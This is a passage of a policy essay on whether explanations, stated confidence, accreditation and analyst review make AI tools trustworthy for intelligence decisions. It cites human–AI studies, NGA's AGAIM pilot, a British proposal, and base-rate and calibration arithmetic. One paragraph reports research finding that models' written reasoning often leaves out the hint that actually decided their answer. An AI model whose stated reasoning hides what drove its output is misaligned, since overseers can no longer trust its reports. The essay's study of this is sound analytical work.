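The explanation may also misdescribe the classifier. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that many after-the-fact explanations of neural networks are hard to validate and that some methods have failed basic sanity checks. Some researchers would therefore restrict high-stakes decisions to models simple enough to read directly. That would rule out neural networks, which work best on images, sound and ordinary language, the material that makes up most of what intelligence agencies collect.

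### Citations and written reasoning

Language models usually offer citations and written reasoning, since a page of prose has no single score to divide up. A citation lets a reader open the source and check whether it supports the claim. If the chatbot in the cargo-ship case had linked "nuclear components" to a line of the manifest, the analyst could have read that line. But a model can also cite a real document that doesn't support its claim, so a citation protects only readers who open the source.

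Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but it is harder to check whether that reasoning shows how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now well out of date, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. Still, the result shows that fluent, plausible reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. An analyst can check the reasoning as an argument, but shouldn't treat it as evidence of how the model worked.

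Uncertainty is also harder to extract from prose. One rough method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, a paper written for the nuclear industry, treats measures of uncertainty as supporting information that can flag doubtful answers, but warns that a model "can be very certain of an inaccurate answer". If the chatbot had misread the manifest the same way ten times, the matching answers would have made the report look more reliable.

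### A checklist for AI tools

American officials have tried to hold AI tools to the standards that human analysts already follow. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine of these. Analysts must describe their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from judgement, consider alternatives, address the customer's needs, argue logically, explain changes from earlier judgements, judge accurately and use visuals well. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns the nine standards into a checklist, MAST, which scores a tool from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each.

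For example, a summarising tool does well on separating evidence from judgement if it states how many reports a summary draws on and links to them. It does badly on alternatives if it gives only one summary of thin, noisy data that would support several. The checklist's great advantage is that intelligence staff already know its terms. Its weakness is that it mostly rates how a tool presents its results. Even under "accuracy", Blasch and colleagues' guidance is largely about stating likelihoods clearly and precisely, which a tool can do while being wrong.

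*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a design method built around the checklist. A design team sets a target score for each standard, devises features to reach it, asks outsiders to rate mock-ups, and then builds and tests a prototype. The researchers used the method to make READIT, an experimental tool that groups and summarises documents for intelligence analysts. They abandoned an early design for monitoring social media because they had no suitable data, and instead built two versions of a tool for news reports. The richer version let users open the original documents, see clusters of related topics and read about the technology, while the other did the same basic job with little explanation.

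*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security used READIT. Each analyst had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat to a fictional city and write 250 words on it. They worked from thousands of invented news reports, some of them deliberately misleading. Four researchers scored the analysts' write-ups against the known answer.

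| Average result | Richer version (11 analysts) | Leaner version (12 analysts) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist rating by users (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust in the tool (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Score for the written report | 2.82 | 3.33 |

Only the difference in checklist ratings is statistically significant. The differences in general trust and report quality could easily be due to chance, although on a separate questionnaire the richer version scored significantly higher for trust in the tool's purpose. Cohen and colleagues also report that users of that version took about ten minutes longer on average.

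Twenty-three analysts are too few to show that explanations don't help. The same team got a firmer result from a larger experiment, in which 146 airport security officers decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with advice from face-matching software. Officers with the richer version trusted the software significantly more (4.62 against 4.18) but were not significantly more accurate (77% against 75%).

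A tool designed around a checklist can be expected to score well on it, though Salehi and colleagues reasonably reply that outside users, not the designers, gave the ratings. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that neither experiment checked whether people's trust matched how well the software performed. The results therefore support MAST as a way to make tools that people trust more, but don't show that it produces calibrated trust. One of READIT's explanatory features may even have misled its users. Analysts were looking for anomalies, and large bubbles on the topic chart marked what was normal, but the researchers suspect that some analysts thought they marked what was important.

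### What explanations do to people's choices

Testing whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad requires tasks with known answers and an AI that is sometimes wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three such tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by either the LIME algorithm or a person. For the logic questions, it was a short argument prepared by a researcher.

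On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than the AI or unaided people. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on two of the three tasks. Book reviews were the exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Highlights chosen by a human did no better than LIME's, so the problem was not simply that the explanations were poor.

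Earlier studies had often found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They now follow 8 more right outputs and 2 more wrong ones, so they make more correct decisions overall. But if following a wrong output does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as for the commander who feared a war with China, the 2 extra mistakes add 18 units of harm and the 8 extra correct decisions prevent only 8.

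*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely examine each explanation an AI gives, and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. The paper tested ways to make people think harder. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

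When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown the explanation right away followed the AI 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three more demanding designs combined. Those three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's works better than a short wait. Researchers nevertheless often cite it as evidence for committing first.

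The demanding designs also left much of the overreliance in place. On the items where the AI was wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for the demanding designs and 8% for immediate explanations. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 57% with the demanding designs and 56% with immediate explanations. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so a 19-point gain on its mistakes should have added almost 5 points overall. The actual gain of 1 point implies that people had also become more sceptical of good advice and did roughly 5 points worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best reduced overreliance, so an agency that chose its tools by asking users which they liked would tend to pick ones that reduced it less.

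*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. Relative accuracy did matter. Combinations beat both partners when the people were more accurate than the AI, and did worse than the AI when it was more accurate than the people. In one set of experiments they describe, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging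 when to overrule the AI.

None of those experiments used a current language model, but more recent work suggests that prose explanations have much the same effect as highlighted words. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them more likely to adopt the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is worrying if the explanations are meant to start a conversation between a minister and an analyst. In contrast, people relied less on wrong answers when those answers came with sources. This fits the idea that an explanation helps most when it gives people something outside the system to check.

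The main challenge to this pessimistic view came in September 2026 from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When the system gave explanations but participants didn't get this feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both, the combination did better by 0.30, though this estimate rests on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues argue that people can't learn which explanations to believe unless they find out when the system was wrong.

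This is plausible, but no experiment in the collection varied the feedback, and the papers that provided it may have differed in other ways. In the beer-review experiment, Bansal and colleagues told everyone after each item whether they had been right, and explanations still added no benefit beyond the AI's stated confidence. So feedback may be necessary for explanations to work, but it isn't always enough. It is also scarce in intelligence, where the right answer may never come out, as with the Chinese ship's cargo.

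Most of these participants were ordinary people doing short tasks with little at stake, and intelligence analysts may well be more careful. But the READIT experiment, which used analysts, offers no sign that explanations helped them.

### What analysts do with stated uncertainty

If explanations mainly persuade, the other half of the 2020 proposal, having systems admit when they are unsure, might still work. It gives people a reason to stop even if they don't understand how the system works. In July 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, published *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report on how analysts deal with uncertainty information from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar tools. The report opens with the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The crew of an American warship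 had conflicting information about an approaching aircraft, mistook it for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The report reviews earlier research and sets out a plan to interview analysts at four national laboratories, show them model outputs that express uncertainty in different ways, and ask how they would interpret them. It contains no findings about analysts because the interviews had not begun when it appeared. Dreslin and Baweja write that how analysts respond to such information "remains unclear". Even when complete, the interviews will show only what analysts prefer and believe they would do. Dreslin and Baweja list a controlled experiment on trust, reliance and accuracy as future work.

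The earlier research they review is partly encouraging. In one study, novices who saw a model's uncertainty reported slowing down and thinking more analytically. In another, an assistant for medical experts flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each side, and the experts reviewed more of the contentious cases as a result. But a third study found that when tasks were complex and uncertain, people relied on AI more, but less appropriately. This is a concern for intelligence work because most of its important tasks are complex and uncertain.

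The review also makes a proposal look like a finding. Dreslin and Baweja write that users benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain, and they cite Tomsett and colleagues. But Tomsett and colleagues tested nothing. They recommended combining explanations with uncertainty estimates and wrote that research on the combination "remains to be done". Anyone who buys a tool because it is "interpretable and uncertainty-aware" is relying on a reasonable idea that nobody has yet shown to work for intelligence analysts.

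### Explanations for analysts and testers

Defenders of explainable AI can reply that ministers were never the right audience for its explanations. Blasch and colleagues list several uses for explanations besides informing a system's operator, including audits and debugging. Tomsett and colleagues want developers to work out what each type of user needs before choosing an explanation. On this view, a minister does not need to understand a highlighted patch of camouflage, as long as someone who understands it sees it first.

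The reply is convincing in the case of testers. A tester who examines a few dozen explanations and keeps seeing camouflage highlighted can form a hypothesis, photograph the same vehicles in other patterns, and count how often the software gets them wrong. The count establishes whether the explanations pointed to a real fault or were misleading. Testers also know the right answers, so they get the feedback that people seem to need to learn from explanations.

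The case for explanations is less convincing for analysts. The participants in these experiments used the AI directly and saw its explanations as they worked, so they were more like analysts than ministers. A chatbot's fluent justification can persuade an analyst just as it persuaded them. Expertise may help, but only if it applies to the task. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but being better than the AI at the particular task made a large difference. An analyst who has spent years reading cargo manifests is therefore well placed to use an explanation of how software read one. But the software's users are probably more likely to be analysts who turned to it because the manifest was unfamiliar, which leaves them poorly placed to use the explanation.

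Some of what an explanation shows is still worth passing on to a decision-maker in plain words. The analyst could replace a chart that credits 40 points to a gap in a tracking signal with a sentence saying that the software flagged the ship largely because its signal disappeared, and that jamming in the strait often causes such gaps. A commander can weigh that sentence without understanding SHAP, but must trust that the analyst understood the explanation.

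## The case for trusting the analysts and the tests

Decision-makers already depend on analysts for nearly everything else in an intelligence report. A minister who reads that a foreign army has moved missiles towards a border hasn't inspected the satellite that photographed them or met the agent who reported the order. In *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin defines intelligence as "a delegation by decisionmakers of their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. The service observes and interprets for them because a policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner can't go and look at an enemy's missiles.

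If that is right, an AI model is one more instrument inside the intelligence service, and a minister has no more reason to inspect it than a satellite. Reading a good report should require no technical skill. According to Hughes and colleagues, British assessments already work this way, and decision-makers, who have little time, trust the existing checks and take the stated confidence at face value.

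Problems with the alternatives make this view more attractive. Technical detail left one official in the CETaS exercise unable to decide, and explanations often led people to accept wrong answers. Delegation also divides the work sensibly, since the analyst estimates how likely a report is to be right and the commander weighs the harms of acting and of holding back. The commander's task requires no knowledge of software.

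Combining reports is the all-source analyst's job. If the analyst knows that two reports rest on the same classifier and counts them once, the minister doesn't need to know. Delegation therefore answers the best argument for disclosure, which was that a reader may not know when two reports share a classifier. But some readers have no such analyst. NGA (2024), the US imagery agency, says troops can directly access its computer vision through systems such as Maven. An officer who combines those detections with other reports is doing the analyst's job and needs to know what an analyst would.

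In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that commanders must themselves understand enough about AI to challenge it, and need training and experience in how far to trust a model's inputs, process and outputs. They are writing about officers who use AI while directing operations, so they don't really contradict the case for letting a minister delegate. But that case may be weaker for decision-makers who use AI more directly.

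Decision-makers can delegate without taking the intelligence service's word for everything. Before a service relies on a new claim from a human agent, it considers the agent's access, motives and past reporting. For AI, the equivalent is for an analyst to weigh the system's error rates and limits, backed by tests from a body that decision-makers have reason to believe.

### What the analyst has to weigh

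Hughes and colleagues hold that the organisation producing an assessment "remains ultimately responsible" for evaluating the AI methods behind it. They also describe how its analysts could turn technical measurements into words a minister can use.

The analyst starts with several measurements, including precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases it flags. Suppose an area contains 160 missile launchers and the software flags 100 objects, of which 80 are launchers. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Precision matters if the report says that a particular object is a launcher, while recall matters if it says that an area is empty. This software would be a poor basis for calling an area empty because it missed half the launchers.

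The next step reduces these measurements to two, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. The analyst then combines them into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which helps determine how the report words probabilities and what analytical confidence rating (a separate statement of how strong the evidence is) it gives.

Each step makes the result easier to read but discards information. For example, a system that was right 90% of the time in each of five operations has the same average as one that scored 70%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. The second system might be a bad choice for a sixth operation that resembles the one where it scored 70%. A single rating could hide this, so the analyst should consult the full record when choosing words to express probability. The analyst should also be free to leave the AI out. One official interviewed by Hughes and colleagues used the term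 "context assurance" for judging whether a model suits the question at all. Hughes and colleagues advise against using an opaque model where an explainable method could answer the question fully.

"Responsible" can mean that someone will answer for a mistake or that someone is able to prevent it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Balis and O'Neill cite, argues that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures. Accountability may deter carelessness, but it doesn't help a commander who must act today on an error that the analyst had no means of finding. Delegation requires analysts with the time, data and expertise to find errors, as well as someone who will answer for them.

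The case for trusting the analysts and the tests also depends on an analyst weighing the evidence. In April 2026, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* described a report the agency had produced entirely with AI. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. If no one weighs the evidence in a report, responsibility presumably passes to whoever allowed the system to publish. That official can judge how well the system usually performs but hasn't read the report, so trust in it has to rest almost entirely on the tests.

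### What the American pilot examines

Accreditation is a formal decision that a system, or the process that tested it, meets a set standard. In late August 2024, NGA announced a pilot called the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). According to NGA, accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures".

NGA's assessors are therefore meant to examine how a team built and tested its model. The announcement doesn't list specific checks, but its wording would cover questions such as where the training images came from, whether the team kept its test images separate, and whether it tried the model in bad weather or against camouflage. A team could follow excellent procedures, record its model's errors honestly, and still produce a model that often confuses lorries with missile launchers. Accreditation of this kind is a reason to believe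 the stated error rate, but it doesn't mean the rate is low enough for a commander's purpose.

DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that the pilot would cover both generative AI and traditional computer vision, and that NGA hoped it would lead to common standards across the Defense Department. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, put more emphasis on models that interpret images than on those that write text. His main concern was positive identification, or certainty about what an object is, because a mistake could end with the United States apologising for an attack. SpaceNews reported that many details of the pilot were still undecided, and that Whitworth also warned of clever adversaries who would "confound" training data and models.

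By May 2026 the work had expanded to include outside companies. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a "computer vision model accreditation campaign", apparently a continuation of the pilot, in which companies can put their algorithms through a 90-day validation process. Passing could help them win government contracts, because the government would regard their models as vetted for operational use. The scheme is clearly under way, but the published accounts give no pass mark, list of accredited models or number of failures, so outsiders can't yet judge how much a pass means.

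The scheme also covers only geospatial models, so it would not have applied to the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. NGA has a separate training course for people who build or use geospatial AI, and planned to ask everyone taking the certification to sign a pledge to do this work responsibly. Signing makes it harder for people to plead ignorance later, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a bad output.

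### The British two-level proposal

When Hughes and colleagues published their study in April 2024, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems and no process for accrediting them. Several officials in their exercise wanted a formal scheme, and one called authoritative statements about the strengths and limits of particular models "essential".

The proposal has a central level and a local one. Centrally, a formal programme would check that each AI system used in intelligence analysis meets minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and has a record of its biases and how its developers addressed them. PHIA, which sets standards for government analysts, would help write the requirements, and technical authorities in the agencies and across government would supply the testers. Locally, each organisation would decide whether a system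 is good enough for a specific problem, and its process for making that decision would then be accredited.

Suppose a department wants to use the software from the earlier election scenario, which detects accounts that post in a coordinated way. The central programme would confirm that the software is secure and properly documented. The department would test it on posts in the relevant language, choose a threshold and record the error rates. An accreditor would examine how the department selects test cases, whether it repeats the test when conditions change, and who can overrule a bad result, but wouldn't rerun the test.

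This division makes sense because a system can be good at one job and bad at another. Bacastow points out in *Partnering on AI Standards in GEOINT* that general standards for AI may not consider whether a model uses the correct borders when it answers questions about countries, which could matter greatly in a military operation. A central tester can't anticipate every such detail. Local testing also lets an agency keep its most sensitive data and questions to itself.

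The weakness is that the organisation that wants the tool also decides whether it is good enough. Accrediting its process helps, but an organisation can follow a sound process and still convince itself to accept a poor result. Some organisations may also lack the staff to test tools themselves. *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, published by the trade association techUK, finds that organisations in the sector range from early adopters to beginners, and that skills shortages in government are one reason for hiring outside testers.

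Systems built by private companies are harder for outsiders to test. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* sets out a method that relies partly on a system card, a standard document about the AI system. The method needs experts from several disciplines, and suppliers may not want to share everything the government asks for. This difficulty is likely to grow. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that the agency has "neither the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch.

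The British government has since published plans for AI assurance in the civilian economy. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the UK's technology department, DSIT, released in September 2025, aims to develop a profession of independent AI testers, but calls the market for their services "nascent". UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing a scheme to accredit organisations that certify companies' AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The scheme resembles the proposal for intelligence, since UKAS checks the certifiers and the certifiers check the companies. But certification of a management system is even weaker evidence about an individual model than accreditation of a test process, so an intelligence agency could hold a certificate and still use a model that is wrong for the question.

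### Why believe the tester?

Passing a test means little if almost everything passes. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 50 are good enough, to two testers who issue identical certificates. The strict tester passes all 50 good systems and 5 bad ones, so a system that passes has a 50 / 55 ≈ 91% chance of being good. The lenient tester passes the same 50 but also 40 bad ones, so the chance falls to 50 / 90 ≈ 56%.

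A minister can't tell these testers apart from their certificates, but can ask how many systems each has failed and what happened to those systems. The strict tester fails 45 systems and the lenient one fails 10. However, a strict tester might also fail only 10 if developers submitted good systems. A better check is to submit a few systems with known faults and see whether the tester finds them.

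It also matters who the tester works for. The British roadmap says that, for the public, the identity of the organisation giving the assurance is as important as the process. NGA's position is awkward because it manages the development of Maven's computer vision and encourages the use of AI while also running the accreditation scheme, AGAIM. When NGA appointed Mark Munsell as its chief AI officer, Munsell took on oversight of AGAIM while remaining director of data and digital innovation. The same official was therefore responsible for NGA's progress with AI and for the scheme that might slow it down. NGA also lists faster adoption of AI among the scheme's benefits.

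NGA can fairly argue that few other organisations have its imagery or its experts, so a fully independent tester might know too little to find the faults. It also has less of a conflict of interest when it tests a company's model, because it would bear the consequences of a bad purchase. These are good reasons for NGA to do the testing, but they don't explain why the same official should oversee both the promotion and the testing. A separate reporting line would be an easy remedy.

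### Errors that get past both

Even a capable analyst and a strict tester will let some errors through. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. It also warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Analysts who share these hypotheses with colleagues may spread an illusion of understanding. Hughes and colleagues add that an analyst must know the subject better than the model does to judge whether its answers are relevant, and nobody can guarantee that the analyst will.

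Defenders of delegation can answer that analysts have ways to catch errors besides reading the output. They can open the cited source, compare the output with reporting that doesn't depend on the model, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer. One official interviewed for the CETaS study wanted procedures that put "meaningful bumps in the road" so that people stop to question the machine. Intelligence services already rely on human sources, even though they also lie and make mistakes.

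This reply is convincing only if the checks work, and accrediting a model doesn't show whether they do. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong. If analysts catch 60 of the errors and reject no correct outputs, 940 outputs go forward and about 4% of them are wrong. If the errors are so plausible that analysts catch only 20, 980 go forward and about 8% are wrong. The model would have the same accreditation in both cases. The minister needs to know the error rate of the analyst and the model together, so testers should measure that as well. They could mix known errors into analysts' ordinary work and count how many get through, as airport security managers do when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray feed.

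A commander who knows that a system has a 4% error rate doesn't know which of its reports are wrong. Accreditation covers a system and a use, but the commander has to act on a single output. The same limit applies to a satellite or a human agent with a good record. Someone has to check the particular claim, and another analyst is usually best placed to do it.

That second analyst needs to see what the first one did. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the alternatives considered and the biases weighed in each source, are left out of the finished document. It proposes that AI tools record each step in a searchable log that others can audit. This would be very useful for high-stakes reports, because a reviewer could trace a claim about a ship's cargo to the question that produced it and the record cited to support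 it. The commander would only need to know that the reviewer had done so. The log only helps if someone checks it, so the procedure should name the reviewer and require a check before certain kinds of action.

### Approvals that go out of date

Leading AI companies now replace their models within weeks. If a company released a new version every six weeks, two newer versions would be out by the time the original passed NGA's 90-day process. The agency could use the approved version and forgo the improvements, or use the newest one without approval. Newer versions are usually better overall but can still be worse at a particular task, such as reading shipping records in Farsi.

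The British proposal handles new versions better than a scheme that approves models one at a time, because an organisation can run each version through the same accredited test process. If the department in the election example keeps several hundred cases with known answers, it can probably test a replacement in days and compare its results with the old version's. It would have to refresh the cases occasionally, since developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. Central security approval would still take time, and would have to cover a supplier's updates as well as the original product.

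An agency can also keep an approved version running on its own computers until it has tested the next one. This is easier with a model the agency controls than with a commercial service, which the supplier may change or withdraw. Contracts should therefore require notice of changes and continued access to the old version. The problem is less severe for specialised image detectors, because an agency may have little reason to replace them every few weeks.

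Track records are harder to replace. Hughes and colleagues recommend historic consistency as one of the two main measures of a model, and their participants asked how a model with no history could earn credibility. A new model has no history, however good its predecessor was. The organisation's history does carry over, including how often its tests have predicted how a model would perform in use.

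### When decision-makers doubt the service

All of this assumes that decision-makers trust the intelligence service. Balis and O'Neill argue that trusting an AI system usually also means trusting whoever provided it, and that trust in the surrounding organisation is the hardest to achieve and arguably the most critical. A minister who thinks the analysts are biased won't be reassured to hear that they have checked the software.

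Political conflict has strained that trust in the United States. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, and revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. Gabbard presented these measures as a way to stop officials from politicising intelligence, but critics say the measures themselves politicise it. In *What They Want to Hear*, an article for the security and law site Lawfare, Curlee (2026) argues that intelligence staff are learning from the firings and revocations that only silence will keep their jobs safe.

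Relying on officials to judge AI is risky whichever side of the dispute is right. If officials have slanted their assessments, decision-makers have good reason to doubt what they say about AI. If officials are afraid to deliver unwelcome news, they may not warn that the software behind a welcome conclusion is unreliable. Accreditation cannot settle the dispute, because the tester usually belongs to the same government and may face the same accusations or pressures.

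Leaders who distrust their analysts might turn to an AI system as a neutral alternative. That would be a mistake, because people still choose the system, its data and the question, and because it would remove the person whose job is to notice when the answer is wrong. An outside tester with secure tenure who reports to the executive and to legislators from more than one party would give them all some reason to believe the test results, although it couldn't make them trust the analysts.

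### Smart risks or assurance first

The officials in the CETaS study wanted a high level of assurance before basing major decisions on AI. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has argued for moving sooner. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach because "It doesn't exist."

Ratcliffe is right that nobody can remove all the risk, and waiting is risky too. One official Hughes and colleagues interviewed warned that a lack of tools to search growing volumes of data could end in "intelligence failure". During the months spent testing a tool, analysts could miss a warning of an attack that it would have found. But most people who ask for assurance only want to know roughly how large the risk is, and it is hard to call a risk smart without measuring it.

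How much assurance decision-makers demand before using a tool should depend on what happens when it is wrong and how soon anyone would notice. Software that suggests which of 500 documents to read first can go into use early if analysts sample the ones it ranks last, because its mistakes usually do little harm and the sampling reveals them. Software that identifies the target of a boarding party or a missile needs much stronger evidence beforehand, because a later correction won't undo the damage. The CETaS officials made a similar distinction when they accepted AI as a reason to investigate but not as sufficient grounds for high-stakes action.

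The line between low-stakes and high-stakes uses is hard to maintain. A document that software ranked first on Monday may be the basis for an operation by Friday, and by then people may have forgotten that nobody tested the software for that purpose. An agency that takes smart risks therefore needs a rule requiring a new check when an output moves from a low-stakes use to a high-stakes one. Correcting course also depends on finding mistakes. This is much easier with a mistranslated sentence, which a linguist can reread, than with a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions, which events may never confirm or refute.

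## Whether anyone knows how reliable the analysis is

A caveat, an explanation or a test certificate can only convey what somebody has already found out about how often a system is right. This is easy to find out for software that reads number plates, because people can check a few thousand plates by eye. It is difficult for much of what intelligence agencies want from AI, and perhaps impossible for some of it. Even an accurate error rate misleads people who apply it to the wrong group of cases.

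### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Suppose software screens ships for weapons. It flags 95% of the ships that carry them and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't, so an official could honestly describe it to a minister as "95% accurate". An agency runs it on 10,000 ships in ordinary ocean traffic, of which 10 carry weapons, and on 10,000 ships that recently called at a port under surveillance, of which 1,000 do.

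| | Ocean traffic | Ships from the watched port |
|---|---|---|
| Ships carrying weapons | 10 | 1,000 |
| Guilty ships flagged | 9.5 | 950 |
| Innocent ships flagged | 99.9 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 91% |
| Guilty ships missed | 0.5 | 50 |

The software is identical in both columns. What differs is the base rate, meaning how common the thing looked for is among all the cases examined. If *r* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases the system catches and *f* the share of other cases it wrongly flags, then

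share of flags that are right = *r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

On the open sea, innocent ships are so numerous that 1% of them outnumber all the guilty ones ten to one. A commander who boards when the probability of guilt is above 50% should therefore board a ship flagged at the watched port but not one flagged on the open sea. A minister who has heard only "95% accurate" would probably expect 95% of the flags to be right in both places.

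Other common measures don't help much. The software classifies 99% of the ocean traffic correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly and find no weapons. Testers can measure precision, the share of flags that are right, only for the mixture of cases in their test. If half the ships in the test carried weapons, this software's precision would be 99%. To make even half its flags right in ocean traffic, its developers would have to cut its false alarms from 1% to less than 0.1%, and raising the threshold enough to do that would probably let more ships carrying weapons through.

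Somebody therefore has to supply the base rate, which usually nobody knows. An agency that knew how many ships carried weapons would need the software less. The number of flags is a poor guide because a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. About 109 flags in ocean traffic imply 10 ships carrying weapons if the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, but 21 if it is 0.9%. If an analyst knows only that between 10 and 100 of the 10,000 ships carry weapons, the chance that a flag is right is somewhere between 9% and 49%, and that range is more useful to a commander than the "95%".

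### Checking a stated confidence

Many systems give a confidence with each output. In principle this gets round the problem, because the confidence can already allow for how rare the thing is. Whether it does depends on system calibration, which requires that, for every confidence level *p*, a share *p* of the outputs given that confidence is correct:

P(output is correct | stated confidence is *p*) = *p*.

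Testers measure this by collecting outputs with known answers, grouping them by stated confidence, and comparing each group's confidence with the share that was correct. Here is an invented test of 1,000 outputs.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | none |

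Engineers often average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group, and call the result the expected calibration error. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.5 points. The table is more useful than the average because it shows that the software is most overconfident when its stated confidence is highest. An analyst with this table could read "95%" as 85%.

A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. If one ship in a thousand carries weapons, software that gives every ship a 0.1% chance of carrying them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which to board. An overall calibration figure can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a translation system always states 90% confidence, but is right 99% of the time in one language and 81% in another. If the agency translates equal amounts of each, the system is right 90% of the time overall and appears perfectly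 calibrated, but readers who rely on its stated confidence will trust translations from the second language 9 points too much.

The remedy is to test each language, sensor or region separately, but that leaves a small sample for each. If 17 of 20 outputs given 95% confidence are right, the system may be overconfident, or the shortfall may be due to chance. A well-calibrated system would get 17 or fewer right about 8% of the time.

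### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

Calibration on past cases carries over to new ones only if the new ones are similar. Distribution shift can therefore undo it, even if only the base rate changes. Suppose the ship software learned from the watched port, where it reports 91% confidence in its flags and 91% of them are correct. The agency then uses it on ocean traffic, where guilty ships are much rarer. The software and the appearance of guilty ships haven't changed, and it still reports 91% confidence, but only 9% of its flags are correct.

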